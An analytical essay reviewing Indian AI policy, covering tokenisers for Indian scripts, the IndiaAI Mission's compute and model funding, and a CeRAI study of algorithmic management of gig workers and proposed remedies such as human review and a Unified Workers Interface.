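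It is less clear that India needs language-specific rules. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI cut Tamil's ratio from 7.63 to 1.98 with a vocabulary twice as large, built by the same general method. Sarvam did better still with an even larger vocabulary. Arimbur and colleagues also checked where tokenisers split Hindi and Marathi words. No tokeniser put more than 35% of its splits between meaningful parts of a word, such as a stem and its ending. A tokeniser can evidently use few tokens even when most of its splits don't follow a word's grammar. The three researchers work for Havon AI, a Mumbai company with a competing tokeniser, but they published their code and raw counts.

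A recent project by Chariot Artificial Intelligence, one of the first four teams the IndiaAI Mission chose to build foundation models, comes closer to what the column proposed. Chariot has designed a shared alphabet that represents 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts with 350 letters, so a model can recognise related words across scripts. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reported up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than OpenAI's tokeniser, and 5% to 8% better performance in Indian languages for the same amount of computing. The performance gain is more interesting than the token reduction, since Sarvam already uses about 3.5 times fewer tokens than GPT-4o for Odia. It suggests that a tokeniser designed for Indian scripts can make a model better at Indian languages as well as cheaper to run.

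### A "DPI for AI"

India's digital public infrastructure gave banks and shops a common payment system. Ravindran and Narayanan want to do something similar for AI, so that a start-up or university need not assemble everything itself. Their proposal has five main parts:

- *Datasets* in Indian languages, for training models.
- *Benchmarks*, or standard tests, that people write in those languages. They reject translations of English tests because these miss how native speakers talk.
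- *Annotation tools* that let large numbers of people label text and speech, with software doing some of the labelling.
- *A fine-tuning marketplace*, where developers could adapt foundation models to particular uses.
- *A model registry*, to track which AI models are in use in important sectors.

They would also share computing power. The comparison with UPI works best for the datasets and benchmarks, because a thousand teams can use the same dataset at once. It works less well for computing power, because two teams cannot use the same GPU at full capacity at the same time, so someone has to decide who goes first.

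A team at AI4Bharat, a laboratory at IIT Madras, is developing benchmarks for Indian conditions, according to Shaastra's *Marking benchmarks* (2026). One question is whether models built in Western countries can recognise common Indian payment scams or a suspicious request for someone's Aadhaar details. A translated American test would probably not include either.

The column makes a more troubling proposal on accuracy, that developers must train AI systems used in India to respect the country's officially recognised borders. It presents this as a matter of factual integrity, but India disputes parts of those borders with China and Pakistan. Indian law may require a company to show the official map, but that doesn't make the map a neutral fact, and a dataset should keep legal requirements separate from facts.

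### Fairness, data rights and regulation

Ravindran and Narayanan argue that India cannot simply adopt foreign definitions of fairness. A speech system may work well in standard Hindi and fail for someone with a regional accent. India also has its own stereotypes, a large informal workforce and many people with little experience of digital services. The argument is strong because a test can only find the biases its designers thought to look for. The column never mentions caste, the most obvious example of a bias particular to India, although CeRAI's IndiCASA covers it.

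Narayanan's most specific ideas about rules are in a second paper from March 2023, *How to Ensure the Fair Use of the Data*. In it, Gopalakrishnan, Dayasindhu and Narayanan (2023) compare three possible chatbots. One answers questions about government budgets and laws, another helps a company's employees with internal procedures, and the third belongs to a start-up that sells answers drawn from customer reviews on shopping sites. They see little difficulty with the first two, because the government and the company have rights to their own data. But the reviews contain personal details, so the shopping sites might need each customer's explicit permission to anonymise and share them, and customers should be able to opt out.

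They define anonymisation as irreversible. They think companies may need people's consent before sharing data with the government, even for the public good, and may deserve payment for the cost of storing and anonymising it. These are good protections, but they make data more expensive, and the shortage of Indian data is the main obstacle in the 2025 column. The paper also leaves out what happens when someone opts out after a company has trained its model, even though it is harder to remove a review's influence from a trained model than to delete the review from a database.

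The government has chosen a light approach to regulation. ThePrint noted that India had no single law on AI. In November 2025 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published its *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which rely for now on existing laws and voluntary measures. Ravindran, one of the column's two authors, chaired the committee that drafted them.

In keeping with this approach, Ravindran and Narayanan's column   calls for tests, safeguards and a registry, but not for licences or fines. The registry is the proposal most likely to affect companies, but its value depends on details they don't give, such as who must register and whether anyone can withdraw a dangerous model. If registration is voluntary, the companies that register will mostly be those that were already careful.

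### The IndiaAI Mission's record

The mission has made most progress on computing. Ravindran and Narayanan welcomed a plan for over 18,000 GPUs in January 2025. Sahdev (2026) reports in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* that the mission had more than 38,000 by August 2026, and that Indian researchers and start-ups could rent them for about ₹65 an hour. In 2018 the older IITs had fewer than a hundred or so GPUs each.

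The government has also funded models. According to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), a minister told Parliament in August that the government had selected 20 proposals, 12 for large models and eight for small ones, and that the applicants would keep the intellectual property. The models already launched included two from Sarvam (with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters), a speech model from Gnani.AI, multilingual models from BharatGen and a video generator from Avataar AI. Swaroop (2025) recalled in *Let's forge our own path amid a foundational tug of war* that the information technology minister had promised Indian foundation models by the end of 2025. Three models attracted attention at a summit in February 2026, according to Madgula's *The Indian Indigenous AI Model Map* (2026), so the programme was at most a few months late.

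The mission has followed the column's advice to build both large and small models and to focus on Indian languages. None of the launched models the minister named is specifically for security or healthcare, though a hospital could adapt a general one.

The government had approved 9.3 million GPU hours for 237 projects, which is about 245 hours, or ten days of continuous use, for each of the 38,000 GPUs. Unless the teams building foundation models have a separate allocation, most of the capacity must be idle or serving other customers. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) suggests that the suppliers are looking for buyers abroad. Demand in India may be weak, or foreign firms may simply pay more than ₹65 an hour.

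Sahdev thinks the mission has its priorities wrong. He writes that computing subsidies take up more than 40% of its budget, even though computing gets cheaper every year without India's help and nobody else will collect data in India's many languages. He is right about the data, but he acknowledges that the subsidy speeds India up by a few years. That is a long time in AI, and a doctoral student who needs a GPU in 2026 can't wait until 2030 for a cheaper one.

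The government may get some of its money back. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reported that the government was set to receive shares in the company in return for subsidised computing. At Sarvam's valuation of $1.5 billion, the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million.

### The debate over Indian foundation models

In the Times of India article *We need to Replicate Aadhaar Experience in Foundational AI*, Krishnan and his co-founder Dayasindhu welcomed the mission's interest in Indian problems but would have preferred a single national team. It would build general-purpose models comparable to the world's best, and others could then develop smaller models from them. They fear that the United States and China might restrict access to their technology. They also think a national mission would attract leading researchers of Indian origin who might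 ignore an ordinary job offer, as Aadhaar once attracted volunteers.

A single team could pool scarce experts and data more easily than 20 separate projects could. The comparison with Aadhaar is weaker, because Aadhaar had no foreign competitors, whereas an Indian model has to compete with foreign ones that keep improving. Krishnan and Dayasindhu partly acknowledge this by suggesting that the government offer customers incentives to use Indian models at first, much as UPI is free for its users.

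They end by asking who could be the Nandan Nilekani of AI. Nilekani, the Infosys co-founder who led Aadhaar, has said that India should not invest in building large language models, according to Outlook Business' *Why India Must Build Its Own Language Models*, a reply by people who disagree with him. The Wadhwani Foundation's *India's pragmatic path to large language models (LLMs)* also argues that the government should not concentrate on building models from scratch, because they are expensive and the technology changes quickly. On this view, public money does more good in applications that people can use now.

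The applications-first argument is convincing for most businesses, and close to what Narayanan himself wrote in 2023, but it doesn't address the risk that a foreign supplier might cut off a service on which a ministry or the army depends. Ravindran and Narayanan's division by sensitivity handles this risk better than either rival because it limits the expense to cases where losing access would do serious harm. The division needs a much more exact list than "national security, healthcare, and governance", which could cover much of what the state does.

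Suri (2025) argues in *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle*, a paper for Carnegie India, that the government has concentrated on chips and Indian-language models and neglected talent, data and research. He wants four to six well-funded research centres with globally competitive salaries, and a substantial AI programme within the Anusandhan National Research Foundation, which Parliament created in 2023 to fund research. Ravindran and Narayanan also ask for fundamental research, but they don't name a funder or an amount.

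Their column also has nothing on training or keeping researchers, although a shortage of good research students came first among the obstacles itihaasa found in 2018. The minister's reply in August listed GPU hours, prototypes and 58 approved centres of excellence, but ANI reported no figure for fellowships. According to the survey Suri cites, nearly all of India's top AI researchers went abroad in 2019, but almost 20% stayed in 2022. India can rent more GPUs within months, but a new doctoral student takes about five years to train, so training researchers is the most urgent part of the programme.

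## What did the gig-work study find, and would its remedies work?

Many Indians already work under algorithmic management, in which software directs their work. A courier's app, for example, offers orders, sets the pay, tracks the journey and can suspend the account. India had 12 million gig workers (people paid by the task) in 2024–25, up from 7.7 million four years earlier, according to a government survey cited in Chambers' *EPF Compliance in the Gig Economy*.

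Kumar and Narayanan (2026), in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, studied the experiences of drivers, couriers and home-service workers who get work through apps. They found that apps had made work much easier to get, but workers often couldn't find out why their pay had changed or get a person to reverse a penalty. Their proposal for human review is good. Their most ambitious idea, the Unified Workers Interface (UWI), is riskier. This open protocol would give each worker one identity, work history and reputation across all platforms. The government has since started building the protocol's most useful part.

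### How they did the study

For the report, which CeRAI launched in 2025, Kumar and Narayanan interviewed 16 workers in Delhi and Bengaluru, mostly in person and in Hindi or Kannada. They also visited "dark stores", the small warehouses used for deliveries that take only minutes. They interviewed another 21 people by video, including the chief executive of the grocery company BigBasket, the head of data science at its competitor Zepto, two representatives of the All India Gig Workers Union and several academics.

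Kumar and Narayanan interpreted the interviews with ideas from three thinkers. John Rawls held that inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged. Amartya Sen judged freedom by what people can really do, not by the choices they formally have. Johan Galtung used "structural violence" for harm that social arrangements cause by keeping people from meeting their basic needs. Sen's idea is the most useful here, because a driver may be free to log off at any time and still be unable to contest an unfair rating. They also apply Galtung's term to support chatbots, which makes their criticism more emotive without adding much information.

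### What workers and companies gained

One unemployed electrician looked for customers in person and handed out visiting cards, without success. After joining a platform, he could provide for his family and pay off his debts. Rawls's test requires a comparison with an alternative, which for him was having no work.

Workers can now sign up in hours instead of days, without losing a day's wages to attend an interview. Some apps show earnings in real time, and some log drivers off after a set number of hours to prevent fatigue. Companies can recruit faster and more cheaply, which matters in a business where people leave often, and they can check locations and identities to catch fraud.

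Still, many workers took gig work because they had few other options. In a survey of food couriers that Kumar and Narayanan cite, about 32% were unemployed before they joined. Most of the study's 16 workers didn't expect machines to replace them, since machines can't climb stairs or deal with potholes. A dark-store executive preferred people to robots, partly because he couldn't push a robot to work faster.

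### Pay, penalties and chatbots

When asked who decided their orders and pay, workers named a supervisor, a store manager or "a team in Bangalore". Kumar and Narayanan stress that many of these decisions are automated, but the workers were at least partly right, because people at the company set the pay rates and write the rules. In Delhi, the researchers saw couriers switch off their accounts to protest a pay cut, while new recruits earned more for the same work. The company raised the pay and the strike ended, so people there could evidently override the software.

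*There's no ghost in the machine!* (Sanjay, Chami and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point from interviews with 26 workers and five union organisers. It argues that managers and software form one system, and that managers use the software as an excuse.

All 16 workers brought up the app's chat support. It helped with urgent problems, such as contacting a customer, but it handled disputes over pay, penalties and deactivated accounts badly. Workers used to take these to a local representative, but companies cut most of those staff after the pandemic. One worker said a chatbot "does not listen to or understand our issues".

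The selfie checks, which are meant to confirm who is working and whether they are in uniform, produced both false alarms and missed violations. One platform penalised a worker for not wearing the company T-shirt even though he had it on in the photograph. Another worker said a friend sometimes used his account and the check didn't detect it.

In the most severe case, a company fined a food courier ₹3,200, possibly a large part of a week's income, after a single customer complaint. This story is second-hand, and Kumar and Narayanan don't give the company's side.

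Kumar and Narayanan also heard that apps send workers fewer orders as they get close to a bonus. Zomato couriers in Bengaluru told Sanjay and colleagues the same thing, and said the orders went to riders several kilometres away. The two accounts may not be independent, because Kumar and Narayanan interviewed someone from IT for Change, which co-produced the other study. People also tend to remember the bonuses they narrowly missed. Researchers could settle the question by using the platform's records to compare couriers who are two orders short of a bonus with others nearby who have no bonus at stake.

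### How far to trust the findings

Kumar and Narayanan had no such records, and 16 interviews cannot show how common a problem is. They also don't break down the interviewees by sex, type of work or time in the job. These details matter because ride-hailing drivers' experiences depend heavily on their background and how long they have been driving, as Chakraborty and Heeks found in *Gig Worker Response to Algorithmic and Other Management Practices in India*.

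Larger surveys support the main complaint. The research group Paigam surveyed 10,000 ride-hailing and delivery workers in eight cities, and Sanjay and colleagues report that over 68% complained of unexplained deductions. (Kumar and Narayanan give the 68% for cab drivers only.) A separate survey of 5,000 people found that 85% worked more than eight hours a day. The surveys show that unexplained deductions are common, but not how many were mistakes.

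Kumar and Narayanan disclose that one of them used to work for a gig platform. According to The Tribune's *CeRAI calls for human-centric AI in gig work*, Kumar drew on his experience at Zomato. That experience probably helped him understand how platforms operate, and the findings are unflattering to the industry. But none of the complaints in the report names a company, while Sanjay and colleagues name Swiggy, Zomato, Urban Company and Amazon. Some of the recommendations are also gentle, such as a code of conduct that the industry would help write.

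Kumar and Narayanan concede that policy now rests on "limited studies and anecdotal evidence". They want platforms to assess their algorithms with academic laboratories and publish the results, but platforms that expect damaging results are unlikely to volunteer.

### A right to explanation and human review

Kumar and Narayanan want a law requiring platforms to explain, in simple language, any automated decision that closes an account or greatly reduces a worker's earnings. If the worker appealed, a person would have to review the decision.

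They drew up a sample notice in which the platform tells a worker that it has suspended the account for 72 hours because a selfie didn't match, and includes the image. The worker has 48 hours to appeal, and can see who is handling the case and when to expect an answer. This would be much better than a one-line message about a "policy violation". But the sample allows 24 to 72 hours for a decision, so an innocent worker could serve the whole suspension before winning the appeal. For short suspensions, the platform should let workers continue until a person has looked at the evidence, unless someone's safety is at risk.

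The reviewer also needs the authority to change the outcome. A worker told Sanjay and colleagues that a network fault had stopped a job offer from reaching him and that Urban Company's app had recorded it as missed. He reached a person at the company, who said it couldn't help because he hadn't accepted the job.

Sanjay and colleagues therefore think that explanations and human reviewers are not enough. They want workers and their unions to help design the software, and a ban on automated deactivation unless an independent body reviews it. They are right about deactivation, because the platform's own employee is a poor judge of a decision that takes away someone's living. But using an outside body to review every ₹20 dispute would be too slow and expensive.

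International law has moved towards the proposal. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, adopted Convention 193 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. According to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026), the treaty lets workers request a written explanation of significant automated decisions that harm them, and a review with "appropriate human involvement". These rights cover non-payment, suspension and deactivation. The treaty leaves governments to define "appropriate", and negotiators ran out of time to finish the more detailed guidance.

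Another gap, as Bot Populi points out, is that platforms need not disclose the goals they set for an algorithm or the kinds of data it uses. Garcia (2026) explains in *ILO adopts a convention setting standards for the gig economy* that the convention also requires ratification and national laws.

Indian states offer less. Karnataka's 2025 act requires platforms to tell workers, in a language they can understand, how to get information about the automated systems that affect them. Sanjay and colleagues object that the act creates no body to hear challenges to an algorithm's decision and gives unions no right to the information. They add that Rajasthan's 2023 act doesn't deal with algorithms.

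### Redesigning the app

Kumar and Narayanan also list nine harmful features of gig apps. Some belong to the business model, and others are "dark patterns", meaning screens that trick or pressure people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. These are five of the nine:

| Problem | What the worker experiences | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| False urgency | 5 to 10 seconds to accept a job | At least 30 to 60 seconds |
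| Moving targets | Bonus rules change without warning | 7 to 14 days' notice |
| Biased ratings | Blame for a restaurant's delay | Automatic adjustment for delays, traffic and weather |
| Unpredictable scheduling | No way to plan the week's income | Bookable slots with minimum hourly earnings |
| Excessive monitoring | All-or-nothing tracking permissions | Separate switches and a log of the data collected |

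To deal with hidden costs, they suggest that apps estimate what a worker will keep after expenses. Their example is a 5.2 km trip that pays ₹168, on a vehicle that travels 35 km on a litre of fuel. Fuel costs ₹110 a litre and maintenance ₹2.50 a kilometre:

₹168 − (5.2 ÷ 35 × ₹110) − (5.2 × ₹2.50) = ₹168 − ₹16 − ₹13 = ₹139

The estimate is useful but too high, because it leaves out the ride to the pick-up point. If that ride were 3 km, fuel and maintenance would cost another ₹17 and the worker would keep ₹122.

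Their model offer card for the same trip contains a more telling mistake, because the itemised pay falls short of the promised range of ₹168 to ₹192. The card lists a base of ₹90, ₹48 for distance, a surge multiplier of 1.2 and a fee of ₹6. Even if the multiplier applies to both the base and the distance, the total is (₹90 + ₹48) × 1.2 − ₹6, or about ₹160. The card is only an illustration, but it shows how an explanation can look complete and still be wrong. A regulator should check that the breakdown comes from the calculation that sets the pay, and that it adds up.

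Workers also might not read or understand all this. One of the 16 workers had never opened the tab with his performance data, and another said workers wouldn't understand the "maths" even if companies explained it. A single figure for take-home pay would probably help most people more than a page of components, though a union handling a dispute would want the components too.

The government and universities would keep a public catalogue of harmful designs. Platforms would check their own apps against it and report voluntarily, though the worst platforms have the least reason to take part.

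### Data gigs

Kumar and Narayanan want gig workers to earn extra money by preparing data for AI systems. They developed the idea with the PIEX lens from Narayanan's book. The delivery or ride app would offer the tasks, annotation companies would supply them, and charities would help with training. There would be three tiers:

1. Beginners would take photographs, record short speech samples in local languages, check addresses and add simple labels to images.
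2. Skilled annotators would label text by intent or sentiment, divide up recordings, or judge which of two AI answers is better and why.
3. Leaders would check datasets for bias, review outputs that might be unsafe and mentor other workers.

Uber has already tried digital tasks with drivers in India. The bottom tier, where everyone starts, is the weak point because AI can now do much of the simple labelling itself. *Lessons from Online Gig Work in India and Indonesia*, by Natarajan, Barua and colleagues, reports that employers, experts and some online workers said demand for simple tasks was shrinking. Its figures from online job platforms showed only a weak effect that wasn't statistically significant, but AI has improved a lot since. Demand for speech recordings in poorly covered Indian languages is more likely to last, since developers still lack that data.

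Kumar and Narayanan give no pay rates and don't estimate how many people could reach the third tier. Natarajan and colleagues also found that India gives online gig workers almost no social protection. A courier who labels images between orders might therefore have two insecure jobs managed by software, with less protection for the labelling than for the deliveries.

### One delivery through the UWI

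The UWI is meant to do for work what UPI did for payments. It would be a set of common rules, not an app, and a neutral body would run it. Suppose a courier named Ravi makes a delivery that pays ₹168:

1. *Identity.* Ravi proves who he is with a national ID and receives a portable address, such as ravi@uwi, that works on every platform.
2. *Discovery.* A platform publishes the delivery as a "work packet", a standard description of the task, place, employer and pay. Ravi's app shows that he is available nearby.
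3. *Interaction.* He accepts, and the two sides exchange a digital contract in a standard format.
4. *Reputation.* He delivers the food and the customer rates him. The system adds the job and the rating to his permanent record.
5. *Settlement.* A "work complete" signal triggers his payment through UPI. At the same moment the platform pays a contribution into a social-security fund, and the system records it under his identity.

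Indian law caps a platform's contribution at 5% of what it pays its workers, so it would owe at most ₹8.40 on this delivery. Kumar and Narayanan say the money would come from the platform, but a platform could recover some of it by paying couriers less.

### What the government has already built

Their report is out of date in saying that the gig-work provisions of the Code on Social Security, which Parliament passed in 2020, were not yet in force. The code took effect on 21 November 2025, according to Bhatt & Joshi Associates' *India’s Gig Economy Workers Under Social Security Code 2020*, and the government issued the detailed rules in May 2026. Platforms must contribute 1% to 2% of their turnover, subject to the 5% cap, and each worker gets a portable account number linked to Aadhaar, as Outlook Business' *Gig Workers Secured Under New Labour Codes as Aggregators Must Pay 2%* reported.

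To qualify for benefits, a person must work at least 90 days in a financial year for one platform, or 120 days across several, according to LatestLaws' *Ministry of Labour and Employment notifies rules under the four labour codes*. Under the draft rules, a day worked for three platforms counted as three days, according to Outlook Business' *Centre pre-publishes draft rules for four labour codes*. By that count, a courier who worked for three apps every day would qualify in 40 days.

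The government also told platforms to connect their systems to eShram, its register of informal workers, by 21 June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *India mandates aggregator onboarding to eShram portal to expand social security coverage*. Together, eShram and the account number do much of what the UWI would do for social security, because they can identify a worker on any platform and help add up the days worked.

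The benefits themselves are less advanced. It was October 2026 before the government set up the national board that will recommend schemes, according to Prokerala's *Govt notifies social security boards for gig and unorganised workers* (2026). That month, an official said the government was still considering how to design old-age protection, the Malayalam newspaper Madhyamam (2026) reported. States are also raising money. Telangana's 2% levy on platforms could raise up to ₹2.06 billion a year, according to Reddy (2026), in *Telangana Gig Workers Welfare Fund May Mobilise up to Rs 206 Cr*.

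The UWI's settlement protocol might still be useful. Business Standard's *Turnover-linked levy could be fairer for gig workers than payouts* (2026) reports that platforms now calculate their contributions once a year, but the labour ministry wants to base them on each transaction or payout. Analysts in the article warned that this would fall hardest on ride-hailing companies. Suppose a company counts only a ₹20 commission as turnover on a ride that pays the driver ₹168. A 2% levy on turnover would cost it 40 paise, while a 5% levy on the payout would cost ₹8.40. The payout levy raises far more for workers, and it requires the kind of payment-by-payment record that the UWI would keep.

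### Ratings, surveillance and employee status

Since social security is already partly covered, the UWI's main novelty is a shared job market with portable reputations. This would help couriers with excellent ratings, who could change platforms without starting again at the bottom, but hurt those with bad ratings. At present, a worker whom one app has treated unfairly can start afresh on another. A permanent record would weaken this freedom to leave, which one of the people Kumar and Narayanan interviewed said keeps platforms honest.

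The study's remedy is to make ratings fairer by adjusting for traffic and letting workers add an explanation. Under its proposal, workers would also control what they share, but a platform can refuse to hire anyone who hides their ratings, so that control may be of little use. Old ratings should expire, and a successful appeal on one platform should correct the record on all of them.

A central ledger of everyone's jobs and income would also be a powerful tool for surveillance. Kumar and Narayanan heard that platforms check which rival apps workers use and have deactivated people who protested. Couriers told Sanjay and colleagues that Swiggy's managers watch for gatherings on a map and break them up by sending the couriers orders in opposite directions. A shared ledger could show a strike as it began and who had joined it. Kumar and Narayanan rely on consent and a neutral governing body to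 prevent abuse. It would be safer to collect only what a welfare fund needs, which is how many days somebody worked and what the platform owes, and not where each delivery went.

The UWI also avoids the biggest legal dispute in gig work, over whether these workers are employees. Kumar and Narayanan say it would make the distinction "irrelevant from a practical standpoint", since a verified work history would help people get loans, insurance and social security without being classed as employees. That is true of loans, but a work history doesn't entitle anyone to a minimum wage or paid leave. Chambers notes that gig workers still lack the automatic provident-fund cover that employees have.

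According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *From invisibility to protection*, Convention 193 doesn't settle the dispute either, but it requires governments to classify workers correctly, mainly by how they do the work and how they are paid. The UWI's records could help workers here if they also showed who set each price and imposed each penalty, because those details are good evidence of who controls the work.
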